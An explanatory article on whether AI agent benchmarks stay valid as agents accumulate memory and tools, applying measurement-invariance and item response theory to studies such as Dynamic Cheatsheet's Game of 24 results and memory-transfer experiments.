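# Does a capability benchmark still measure the same thing as an AI agent accumulates memory and tools?

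## What does it mean for a test to measure the same thing as an agent accumulates memory?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that developers and researchers use to estimate what an AI system can do. In psychometrics, the study of tests and what their scores mean, each task is called an item. Early benchmarks were for language models that stayed the same from one test to the next unless a developer retrained them. An agent can change without retraining because it consists of a language model together with its instructions, tools and stored memory. The memory can grow every working day while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

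Suppose a company puts such an agent to work on software maintenance. On day 1, with an empty memory, the agent solves 35 of 100 benchmark tasks. On day 90, it solves 50 of the same tasks. Its weights haven't changed, but it has written notes, saved old fixes and built up a collection of small programs. The 15 extra successes could mean that it has become better at repairing software. They could just as well mean that some of the tasks resemble jobs from the past three months, so it can reuse saved fixes instead of working them out. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and the answer affects both forecasts of how the agent will handle unfamiliar faults and arguments that it lacks some dangerous ability.

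### What changes between day 1 and day 90

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes an agent's memory as a state, Mₜ, that the agent reads from and writes to as it works. At each step the agent receives an observation oₜ and searches Mₜ for anything relevant to oₜ and the task description Q. The result, mₜ, goes into the model's input, and the model chooses the action π(oₜ, mₜ, Q), where π is the fixed rule by which the model turns input into action. The agent also updates Mₜ by turning tool outputs, reasoning and feedback into new memories, and by merging, correcting or discarding old ones. Between day 1 and day 90, π and Q stay constant and only Mₜ differs, which is enough to change the agent's behaviour from its first step.

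In their survey, Hu and colleagues sort stored experience by how far it abstracts from the original episode. Case-based memory keeps past episodes nearly unchanged. MapCoder, a system for writing programs, stores example code that it later retrieves and adapts. Strategy-based memory consists of rules of thumb, plans and workflows. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of steps from web tasks, which the survey says raises success rates and shortens the work without updating the model's weights. Skill-based memory, also called a skill library, holds things the agent can execute, such as the code snippets that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes and reuses.

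When an agent repeats a test, the form of its memory affects how its scores change. A saved case can match a single benchmark item and not affect the others. A strategy such as "reproduce the fault before editing the code" is more likely to help a little on many items. Executable skills can fall anywhere in between. A function that parses dates helps a little in many tasks, while a program that solves a whole class of puzzles does the solving for the agent.

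To compare the agent with its earlier self, a researcher saves its memory, skills and tools at chosen times and tests each saved state, called an accumulation checkpoint. (In machine learning, "checkpoint" usually means a copy of the weights saved during training, but here the weights don't change.) The day-1 test is a cold start, with the memory empty, and the day-90 test is a warm start, with the memory the agent has accumulated. During the day-90 test, the researcher should freeze the memory so that the agent can read it but not add to it. Otherwise item 7 becomes practice for item 8, and the agent changes during the test.

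A later checkpoint may lack information that an earlier one had. *VitaBench* (Yu and Hu, 2026) is a benchmark for deciding, before anyone knows what the agent will need, whether to keep a memory exact, compress it, consolidate it or delete it. On one version of the benchmark, a policy trained to take delayed consequences into account scored 101.5 in joint utility, against 83.4 for the best fixed strategy, so these choices have a sizeable effect. By day 90 the software agent may have condensed a precise fix from day 40 into a vague lesson, and a test item that was easy on day 40 may be hard again.

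The test-taker is therefore a matter of definition. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, treat every evaluation as a table with one row for each system and one column for each item. For agent benchmarks, each row is a model combined with its scaffold, the software around the model that controls search, tool use and recovery from errors. They warn that an ability estimate then partly reflects the scaffold. By the same reasoning, each checkpoint should have its own row, so the day-1 agent and the day-90 agent count as two test-takers even though they share a model.

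### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

People read a score on the 100 tasks as evidence of something more general, such as skill at repairing software. That general attribute is the construct. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook on AI measurement, describes a construct as an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly but try to measure through items that depend on it. *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) distinguishes a construct, which is a theoretical idea and has no score, from a latent variable, which is a quantity in a statistical model that software can score for any test-taker. A statistical model will therefore produce ability estimates for day 1 and day 90 whether or not the two numbers represent the same construct.

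Item response theory (IRT) supplies the estimates. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the chance that a test-taker solves an item as

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's latent ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. On an item with b = 1, an agent succeeds 27% of the time if θ = 0, 50% if θ = 1, and 73% if θ = 2.

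The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination, a, is the steepness of the curve. The same three agents succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time when a = 2, but 38%, 50% and 62% of the time when a = 0.5, so the item with the higher a separates weak from strong agents much better. Truong and Koyejo also give a three-parameter version for multiple-choice tests, P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where c is the success rate from guessing alone. This formula fits memory rather well, since an agent's chance of success has exactly this form if it finds a stored answer with probability c, regardless of its ability, and otherwise has to work the problem out. As c approaches 1, the curve flattens and the item gives less information about θ.

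A test of three items with equal discrimination shows how two different histories can end in one score.

| | Item A (b = −1) | Item B (b = 1) | Item C (b = 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% | 35% |
| Day 90, ability has risen to θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Day 90, θ is still 0, but a saved fix has lowered item B to b = −1 | 73% | 73% | 5% | 50% |

The averages, 35 and then 50, are the software agent's. If its ability has grown, it does better on every item, but if it has only saved a fix, the whole gain comes from item B. Truong and Koyejo prove that under the one-parameter model the total score holds all the information that the responses carry about ability, so knowing which items a test-taker solved adds nothing. Anyone who reports a benchmark as a single average is relying on that result. But the proof depends on each item having the same difficulty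 for everybody, and in the bottom row item B's difficulty changes between day 1 and day 90.

### Measurement invariance and its levels

The missing condition has a name, measurement invariance, and an exact definition. Written for checkpoints, the version that Wu and colleagues give is

F(y | θ, t) = F(y | θ) for all y, θ and t,

where y is the response to an item or a set of items, t is the checkpoint, and F is the distribution of responses. In words: once a researcher knows the agent's ability, learning whether the test took place on day 1 or day 90 adds nothing to a prediction of its answers. Wu and colleagues state the condition for groups of any kind, and they count the same respondents at different times among them. For items that an agent either solves or fails, Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | θ, G) = P(Y = 1 | θ),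 with G for the group. Wells compares it to an instrument for measuring perimeters, whose reading should depend on the perimeter of an object and not on whether the object is a circle or a rectangle.

Scores can rise without violating invariance. In the middle row of the table, the agent does better on every item, but invariance still holds because the three item difficulties are the same as on day 1. In the bottom row, invariance fails because an agent with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of success on item B at one checkpoint and a 73% chance at the other. Such a difference between groups matched on ability is called differential item functioning (DIF). Wells uses the term item parameter drift when the groups are testing occasions.

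The model depends only on the difference θ − b, so these responses cannot distinguish a gain in ability from an equal drop in the difficulty of every item. If memory had made all three items easier by 1 and left ability unchanged, the success rates would be exactly those in the middle row. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs either some anchor items, with independent grounds for assuming that they have not changed, or evidence from outside the test.

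Invariance also has levels, which researchers usually define with the factor model, a relative of IRT for graded scores. The model splits a score into an intercept, a loading times the ability, and a residual: y = τ + λθ + r. The loading λ is the rise in the score for each unit of ability, the intercept τ is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the residual r is the part that ability does not explain. Each level keeps the requirements of the one above it and adds another.

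| Level | What must be equal at both checkpoints | What a researcher may then compare | Rough IRT counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of abilities, and which items depend on which | The structure of the test, but no scores | The same dimensions, with the same items on each |
| Metric (weak) | Loadings | How ability relates to other variables; whether agents keep their rank order | Equal discriminations a |
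| Scalar (strong) | Intercepts | Average ability, and so growth | Equal difficulties b as well |
| Strict | Residual variances | Observed scores, including their spread | None of its own for right-or-wrong items |

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that if even configural invariance fails, either the groups differ in the construct itself or different sets of items measure it, and scale scores are not comparable in either case. *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept*, which follows attitudes to school over time, treats metric invariance as enough to examine whether rank order is stable and what predicts change. For the software agent, metric invariance would support a claim like "the agents that were ahead on day 1 are still ahead", but not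 "this agent has improved by so much", which also requires equal intercepts. When answers fall into categories, thresholds, which play roughly the same role as b, replace intercepts. *Psychometric Properties of the Parent-Infant Caregiving Touch Scale* therefore tests strong invariance by setting loadings and thresholds equal across two occasions.

Specialists disagree about whether the strict level is necessary. William Meredith, who formulated the hierarchy in 1993, held that fair comparison requires it, and Wu and colleagues agree, but most researchers have settled for weak or strong invariance. Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied psychology in which 99% of the studies tested loadings but only 12% tested intercepts, which a claim of growth depends on. The dispute matters much less for items that an agent simply passes or fails, because a and b determine the chance of success at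 each ability, and that chance determines the whole distribution of the response. It matters more for graded scores, because an agent's partial credit on a task may vary widely from run to run on day 1, while on day 90 a stored solution may earn the same credit every time.

Most of these methods assume many test-takers. An item's loading or discrimination describes how success on it varies with ability across a population, but a single agent at one checkpoint has only one ability level. Running that agent a thousand times on item B gives a precise estimate of one point on the item's curve, but not of the slope. Checking metric invariance requires multiple agents of differing ability at each checkpoint.

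Exact invariance is an ideal. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, points out that it requires the difference between two sets of item parameters to be exactly zero, so with enough data a researcher would probably find bias in every item of every test. Borsboom prefers to ask whether the bias is large relative to the effect of interest. On the software benchmark, a saved fix that affects one task in 100 can explain at most one point of the 15-point gain, while saved fixes for 20 tasks could explain all of it.

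Bias in individual items can also cancel out in the total score. Borsboom discusses five analyses of one data set, from a cognitive screening test taken in English or Spanish. All five flagged the same four of the 21 items, three of them easier for English speakers and one easier for Spanish speakers, but the total score was almost free of bias. There is less reason to expect this with agents, because saved solutions mostly make items easier, and Wells warns that drift in a single direction poses the more serious risk to score comparisons. Memories that are out of date or have lost detail make items harder, but the two effects may not balance.

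A benchmark that fails to measure agents' growth may still rank them on a single day. Borsboom's condition is that the changed items have become different items for the whole group, and do not draw on a second attribute that group members have in unequal amounts. If every agent on day 90 has the same skill library, the benchmark is easier for all of them and can still rank them by ability. If agents have accumulated different libraries, those libraries are a second attribute of this kind, which distorts the ranking as well as the comparison over time.

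### Alpha, beta and gamma change

An older scheme sorts the same possibilities by what has changed. Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager proposed it in 1976 for organisational reform programmes in which employees filled in a questionnaire before and after. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions. Alpha change is a change in level while the instrument's calibration and the conceptual domain stay constant. Beta change means that respondents have recalibrated part of the measuring scale. Gamma change means that they now conceive of the domain itself differently.

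*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) describes three kinds of change in ratings. In beta change, an employee uses the rating scale differently, for example by rating a behaviour as 2 before a training course and the identical behaviour as 3 afterwards. In gamma change, a term such as "peer leadership" has come to mean something else to the employee, so comparing the two ratings is virtually meaningless. Alpha change is the real improvement, the difference that remains once a researcher has ruled out the other two.

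The scheme has to be changed to fit an agent, because in a self-report the respondent is also the measuring instrument. A software benchmark has an external check, which is whether the repaired program passes its tests. The score doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its work, so there is no internal standard to drift. Recalibration therefore has to mean that the relation between ability and success has changed, so that a given θ now yields a different chance of solving the item. Gamma change, which in a self-report is a change in how the respondent understands a concept, has to mean that success on the items now depends on a different ability.

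Schmitt and colleagues had already gone some way in this direction by looking for gamma change in the factor structure of the answers and beta change in the loadings. Their procedure omits intercepts, which would be a problem for task success because the most obvious effect of memory is to make an item easier. In an agent, beta change is best treated as a change in a or b while the same ability still drives success, and gamma change as a failure of configural invariance.

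The software agent shows alpha change if its notes have taught it to reproduce a fault first and run the tests afterwards, and its success rate then rises on both familiar code and code it has never seen.

Beta change occurs, for example, when an agent that has stored a login script takes a web benchmark in which half the tasks begin with a tedious login. The planning after the login is as demanding as before, and a better planner still does better, but each of those tasks is now easier at every level of planning skill. Comparing them with the tasks that have no login, whose difficulty hasn't changed, reveals the shift.

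In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The test undergoes gamma change once an agent has stored a program that tries every combination, because success then depends on recognising the puzzle, finding the program and running it correctly rather than on numerical search and reasoning.

The border between beta and gamma change was hard to draw even in the field where the scheme began. Schmitt and colleagues compared three detection methods using ratings that 110 psychology students gave their instructor on two occasions. For 49 of the students, the second rating came just after an exam. Two of the methods led to reasonably similar conclusions, and the third led to rather different ones. With agents, the border is likely to be gradual. One login script makes a task easier, but as the agent gains scripts for searching, filling in forms and checking the result,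 the task at some point becomes one of choosing the right script.

A researcher who has kept an agent's day-1 checkpoint can load it on day 90 and test it again, on the old items or on new ones. In this respect agents are far easier to study than employees, whose earlier selves nobody can retest. Some of the older methods instead ask respondents, after the programme, to rate how things stood before it, so that they make both ratings by the same standard.

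### Memory as ability and as a cause of changed items

In most uses of invariance testing, group and ability are separate things. Speaking Spanish is not a component of the cognitive functioning that a screening test is after, so when language affects an answer the psychometrician knows what to call it: bias. An agent's memory allows no such clean division. Writing the two-parameter model with the memory state M in it shows why:

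P(success on item j) = σ( aⱼ(M) × [θ(M) − bⱼ(M)] ).

Good notes raise the agent's ability, θ. A stored solution lowers the difficulty, bⱼ, of the items it fits and may reduce their discrimination, aⱼ. The same memory store has both effects, sometimes through a single entry, because a well-made function can help generally with forty tasks and completely solve another.

One view counts everything the agent uses as part of its ability. If the test-taker is the model together with its scaffold and memory, then a retrieved solution is as much the agent's own work as a reasoned one, and a company whose agent meets the same faults every month has good reason to be pleased with it. The opposing view starts from Borsboom's causal standard, which the chapter *Validity* adopts. Under this standard, a test is valid for a construct only if the construct exists and variation in it causes the variation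 in scores. *Validity* applies the standard to models that saw the test items in their training data, and concludes that memory then opens a second causal path to the right answer, one that bypasses the target ability. A solution the agent saves on day 40 opens the same path when the task recurs on day 90.

Each position is right about a different construct. Retrieval is part of "getting this company's recurring repairs done" but not of "repairing unfamiliar software." Test scores cannot determine which construct to measure, and they cannot easily show how much of each is present. *Validity* illustrates this with an equation in which a score is the sum of the construct's contribution, a nuisance factor's contribution and item-specific noise. If the nuisance factor affects several items and nobody observes it, a single benchmark cannot separate it from the construct. An agent's memory, however,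 can be inspected, so a researcher can read it, remove it or swap the items it fits. But the researcher has to name the construct first to determine whether a saved fix for item B has made the agent more able or the item easier.

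## How can memory turn a reasoning task into a lookup?

A task becomes a lookup when the agent retrieves a stored answer or a suitable stored procedure instead of working out the solution. For example, *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a written memory that carries over from one problem to the next. On an arithmetic puzzle, one model's success rate rose from 10% to 99% with no change to its weights.

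### How Dynamic Cheatsheet works

The system works through a series of problems x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. In its simpler version, each problem takes two steps:

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

Gen, the generator, is a language model that reads the problem xᵢ and the current memory Mᵢ and writes an answer ỹᵢ. Cur, the curator, is the same model under different instructions. It rewrites the memory after each answer, keeping what looks reusable, correcting or dropping what looks wrong, and shortening the rest. The curator gets no feedback on which answers were right, so a faulty entry stays in the memory as long as it looks correct to the curator.

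The other version adds retrieval and updates the memory before answering:

Rᵢ = Retr(xᵢ, earlier problems and answers, k)

Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ)

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Retr finds the k earlier problems most similar to the new one (k = 3 in the experiments) by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The curator then receives those old problems and answers along with the new problem, and can extract a lesson from them just before the generator uses it.

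### The Game of 24 experiment

In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, such as 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) from 7, 7, 8 and 11. Researchers usually treat the puzzle as a test of search. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), for instance, models each attempt as a path through partial solutions, where each step combines two of the remaining numbers. Suzgun and colleagues gave 100 of these puzzles to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

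| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 12% |
| Detailed instructions, empty memory | 19% | 10% |
| Detailed instructions, with similar past problems and answers pasted in unedited | 6% | 11% |
| Curated memory, no retrieval | 93% | 14% |
| Curated memory with retrieval | 99% | 14% |

Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries combinations of the numbers and operations until one makes 24. The curator saved it to memory, and GPT-4o ran more or less the same program on puzzle after puzzle. The memory barely changed after the first few problems.

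The often-quoted rise from 10% to 99% reflects both memory and detailed instructions that, unlike the plain prompt, encourage the model to write and run code. Memory alone accounts for the rise from 19% to 99%. That gain is still very large, but it depended on curating the stored answers. GPT-4o solved only 6% when it saw its old answers unedited.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same instructions and the same memory system but kept doing the arithmetic by hand. Its score rose from 12% to 14%, a difference of two puzzles that could easily be chance. But Claude did store a program in a companion experiment on 250 equations with missing operators, such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. It scored 45% with the plain prompt, 56% with an empty memory and 98% to 100% with a curated one. Whether a model ends up with a solver may therefore depend a good deal on what it happens to write in its first few attempts. A task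 can also change without any memory. On the same equations, GPT-4o went from 50% to 88% with the detailed instructions alone, presumably because they prompted it to use code.

Suzgun and colleagues did not freeze the memory, so the 99% is an average over a run in which the agent was changing. The agent got only one puzzle in 100 wrong, so the solver must have been in place almost from the start.

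### Later evidence

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) reran Dynamic Cheatsheet on later models, though without the Game of 24. On a mixture of mathematics, science and tool-use questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score fell from 0.54 to 0.52, both with and without retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.59 to 0.58 without retrieval and to 0.56 with it. No single program solves questions this varied. The team's own memory system, ReMem, helped most on benchmarks whose tasks were similar to one another. The correlation between task similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. A benchmark of similar tasks is thus easier to turn into a lookup than a varied one.

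*Tree-of-Experience* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Game of 24, but with a different memory and a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It starts from Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model explores several partial solutions before it commits to one, and adds a store of successful endings, filed under the numbers that remain at each stage. If the agent has learned that 2, 10 and 12 add up to 24, it can finish the puzzle 1, 1, 10, 12 as soon as it has added the two ones, and 3, 5, 10, 12 as soon as it has subtracted 3 from 5. A checking program confirms the arithmetic before an ending enters the store.

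With memory, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 85.3%, and its average number of model calls per puzzle fell from 51.7 to 11.0. Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning patterns that transfer across number combinations, but their description of the mechanism suggests a table of verified endings that cuts most of the search short. Three general-purpose memory systems scored between 58.4% and 61.6% on the same puzzles, below the agent with no memory, so stored experience helped only in a form that suited the puzzle.

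### Answers, programs and strategies

Wei and colleagues use the equation 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0 to illustrate what an agent can keep from a solved problem. It can keep the two solutions, which are useful only if the same equation appears again, or the method, which works for any quadratic. It can also keep a program that carries out the method, like GPT-4o's solver.

In the simplest case, the memory already contains the answer. This can happen even when nobody meant to store benchmark answers. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) documents an example in MemGovern, a memory system that gives coding agents cards about past software repairs. For a benchmark task about a fault in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, the agent retrieved a card that came from an earlier attempt at the same repair. The project's developers later copied that attempt into the official fix, and the card's advice matches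 the benchmark's reference solution. Three cards with this kind of tie to benchmark problems accounted for 7 of the 84 assessments that rated a memory entry as beneficial. How common such overlaps are in the whole collection is unknown.

When an agent can recall the answer to a benchmark item, that item no longer measures the same ability, though other items are unaffected. An agent that is given the official fix shows only that it can apply a fix, which is much weaker than showing that it can find one.

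A single stored program can cover most of a family of related items. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) tests an agent that saves the programs it writes and tries them on related tasks. One set of tasks is GSM-Symbolic, which contains school mathematics problems that share templates but differ in their details. After little exposure to a family of these problems, the agent had one stored program that covered most of them. Similarly, one program covered nearly all the Game of 24 puzzles.

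General strategies are harder to isolate. After 20 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory in the Dynamic Cheatsheet experiment held solution techniques for recurring types of problem. Its score on 30 questions from the 2024 competition rose from 37% with an empty memory to 50%, a difference of four questions. Because such techniques don't supply the answer, the agent still has to recognize when one applies, adapt it and carry it out. The questions therefore still measure mathematical problem-solving, and a higher score can reflect a real gain in it. Some developers try to restrict memory to general strategies. *Memory as Belief* (2026) instructs the model to write down rules and checks that will help with similar problems, and to leave out final answers and computed values unless they are generally reusable.

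Many stored skills fall between a strategy and a program. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a skill for financial spreadsheets that an agent wrote for itself. It names the right software library, lists the usual formula patterns and adds a step that recomputes the target cells from the source data. With it, success on one task went from 20% to 100%. Recomputing the cells is a strategy that would help with almost any spreadsheet, while the list of formulas may come close to a recipe for this one. To tell how much each contributed to the higher score, a researcher would need to test the skill on unfamiliar tasks.

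### Is finding and keeping a solver an ability?

Researchers disagree most about programs that solve a whole family of tasks. On one view, GPT-4o's 99% no longer measures arithmetic search, because the Python interpreter does the searching. Without the stored program, its success rate was 19% at best. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper that tries to define human-level AI by separate cognitive abilities, describes cases like this as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to work around a serious weakness in another. It warns that the workaround hides the weakness.

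A remembered method can fail when the task changes slightly. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the Game of 24 that also allows factorials, so 4, 1, 1, 1 can be solved as 4! × 1 × 1 × 1. Gemini-3-Flash found this solution with no memory. With a memory full of puzzles solved by the four basic operations, it kept trying those operations and missed it. Across the 350 items that set this kind of trap, its score fell from 71 to 44 when it could see the full history. The items were designed to provoke such failures, so the drop doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use. The memory held worked solutions rather than a program, but a stored solver limited to the basic operations would also miss solutions that need factorials.

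The other view is that GPT-4o showed ability by thinking of an exhaustive search, writing it correctly, saving it, and later noticing that new puzzles fitted it. Claude had the same opportunity and did not take it. Suzgun and colleagues describe the result as efficient tool use, an ability to recognise when code is more reliable than arithmetic in words. An employer would surely prefer the worker who writes a script after the third puzzle to the one who does all 100 by hand. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) gives an engineering reason to prefer scripts. On a repeated task whose plan never changed, planning made up more than 95% of the text three agents generated. The paper argues that deriving the same plan a fourth time gains nothing, so the agent should save it as a script.

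*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a test for telling a real extension of ability from a contortion. Notebooks and calculators make people more capable because the benefit lasts from one occasion to the next, carries over to new settings and doesn't vanish entirely when the tool breaks. GPT-4o's solver lasts as long as the memory does and works on every ordinary Game of 24 puzzle, but it carries over to little else, and without it the success rate drops by 80 points. By this test, the solver is a poor extension of arithmetic ability, although the habit of writing such solvers might pass.

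The same distinction matters in a dispute over another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, failed beyond a certain number of disks, and at roughly the same point even when the prompt included the complete algorithm. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy in this preliminary test was very high, which the *Comment* takes as a sign of intact reasoning. The two results are compatible, because carrying out a long procedure step by step is a different task from writing it as code. The program is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears,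 since the recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise that a model may simply remember.

Each side has identified a real ability, but the 99% on the Game of 24 is not good evidence of either. GPT-4o's later successes came from running the solver, so they are little evidence of its skill at arithmetic search. They are also little evidence of its skill at finding solvers, because it made that discovery only once. A statistical model that treats the 100 puzzles as separate pieces of evidence would count that discovery nearly 100 times. Claude found a solver for the equations but not for the Game of 24, which shows how little a single discovery reveals. Measuring the ability to find and keep solvers requires many unrelated families of tasks, with a cold start in each, and researchers should count the families in which the agent succeeds. To measure arithmetic search, they should remove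 the solver and the means of writing another.

### How closely agents follow their records

A stored record changes a test only if the agent uses it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely three agents followed the past cases they retrieved. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and a third identifies attacks on a network of connected devices. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model.

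For every task, Xiong and colleagues calculated how similar the new input and output were to those retrieved from memory. For the hospital agent, input similarity was the highest cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new question and any retrieved question. A plagiarism detector for code measured output similarity by comparing the agent's new program with the one in the closest record. For the driving agent, input similarity fell as the distance grew between descriptions of the car's state, goal and recent path, and output similarity was exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²), where v₁ and v₂ are two trajectories. For the network agent, they averaged the relative differences between the features of the data and compared the embeddings of the outputs.

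As the memories filled up, the retrieved cases resembled the new tasks more closely, and the outputs became more like the stored outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. The driving agent showed the same pattern when it ran on GPT-4o and on DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions tend to have similar correct answers, so the agent's answers could match past ones without copying. The plots also show running averages, and two quantities that both rise as the memory grows will appear to move together. Altering the records gives better evidence. When Xiong and colleagues kept the driving agent's choice of past cases but replaced its stored trajectories with the correct ones, its performance differed immediately. When they added random errors to its initial memory, performance fell sharply within 500 tasks. The agent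 was therefore using the content of the records, including the mistakes.

When an agent copies from its memory, its accuracy depends heavily on what is stored there. The hospital agent answered 17% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 cases, 13% when it stored everything it did, and 39% when it stored only answers that matched the answer key. The answer key stood in for a human reviewer, which an agent at work would often lack. Some records closely matched the new question but had little influence on the output. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records with a history of poor results, many of which were of this kind, accuracy rose to 43%.

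*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which an agent had to build a forecasting model from hourly energy data. The agent had a valid model after 9.2 minutes when given 21 notes that closely matched the task, and after 21.4 minutes when given 21 notes from other tasks. But the agent with matching notes settled for the method described in them, and its final error was 0.588, compared with 0.538 for an agent with no memory. This is a single example, but it fits the pattern that closely matching notes make an agent faster but narrow its search.

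The extreme case is an agent taking the same benchmark a second time. If the agent stored its earlier attempts, each new task is identical to a stored one. According to Xiong and colleagues, this is when the agent is most likely to repeat what it did before.

### What lookup does to an item's curve

A simple formula shows what this means for measurement. It is an illustration, not a published finding. Suppose that at checkpoint t the agent has a usable stored match for an item with probability π_t, and that it solves the item with probability s when it uses the match. Without a match, it has to rely on its ability θ, as in the two-parameter model. Its overall chance of success is then

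P_t(θ) = π_t·s + (1 − π_t)·σ(a(θ − b)).

If s = 1, this is the three-parameter model with π_t in place of the guessing rate c. But c is normally a fixed property of an item, and if π_t rises from one checkpoint to the next, measurement invariance fails. This can happen as the agent practises, much as people who practise sums come to remember answers they once calculated.

The table takes an item with a = 1, b = 1 and s = 0.9.

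| Chance of a usable match, π_t | Floor of the curve | Success at θ = 0 | Success at θ = 1 | Success at θ = 2 | Slope at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 58% | 70% | 82% | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 0.025 |

The floor is π_t·s, the success rate of an agent with no relevant ability. The slope at θ = b is (1 − π_t)·a/4, so it shrinks in proportion to the share of attempts that still require a solution. With no stored matches, the success rate of an agent at θ = 2 is 46 percentage points higher than that of an agent at θ = 0. When π_t = 0.9, the gap is under 5 points, and a researcher would need about 48 times as many such items to estimate an ability near θ = 1 with the same precision.

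Lookup also lowers the top of the curve if stored matches sometimes fail. With π_t = 0.9 and s = 0.9, even a perfect solver succeeds only 91% of the time, because it follows a bad record the other 9%. In this example, any agent with θ above about 3.2 would do better without its memory. In the factorial puzzles, an extreme case, s is close to zero for a model that could have found the answer unaided.

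In the formula, a saved answer raises π_t for one item, a saved program raises it for a whole family of items, and a general strategy raises θ but leaves π_t unchanged. If we treat the 100 Game of 24 puzzles as alike, set s to 1 and use the empty-memory score as the unaided success rate, we can roughly estimate π_t. GPT-4o's rise from 19% to 99% corresponds to a π_t of about 0.99, and Claude's rise from 10% to 14% corresponds to about 0.04.

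The flattening depends on weak and strong agents being equally likely to have a usable match. Suzgun and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from memory, and suggest that these models produce too few correct solutions to store and have trouble refining and applying what they keep. If more capable agents build better memories, π_t rises with θ and the curve can stay steep. The item then still separates strong agents from weak ones, but partly by how well they store and retrieve solutions.

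## How much of an agent's gain carries over to tasks it has not met?

Transfer is the part of an agent's gain that carries over to new tasks. Measuring it is the most direct way to tell whether the agent has gained a wider ability or is only looking things up. In experiments published in 2026, the effect of memory on new tasks ranged from a clear loss to a gain of 17 percentage points or more. The effect depended largely on whether the new tasks required the same habits as the old ones.

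### Testing with the memory off

The simplest experiment runs an agent on the same tasks with and without its memory. The model, instructions and tools stay the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the memory. But the comparison doesn't show how the memory helped. GPT-4o's rise from 19% to 99% on the Game of 24 was measured this way, and a collection of general strategies could have produced the same two scores.

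Switching memory off can also remove more than the stored experience, because a memory system often adds checks, prompts and extra model calls that might raise scores themselves. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared their system, Recuris, with its memory filled and with a neutral starting memory that contained no skills. The machinery alone made no measurable difference on four models. They also ran the starting memory twice on 86 tasks, with four attempts at each. The two averages were identical, but the 95% interval around the difference ran from −7 to +7 points, so a gain of a few points on a test of this size could easily be chance.

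An agent with no memory can also be too weak a baseline. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with plain search, which pastes the most relevant passages from the unprocessed record of past conversations into the prompt. Across three benchmarks and three models, the memory systems scored below plain search in 90 of 99 comparisons. On one set of questions about long chat histories, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 90% correctly with plain search, 63% to 84% with the memory systems, and 18% with no history at all. He, Zhoubian and colleagues call the shortfall relative to plain search the memory tax, and trace it to two causes. Memory systems lose some facts when they condense the record, and they fragment or reword others, which makes those facts harder to find.

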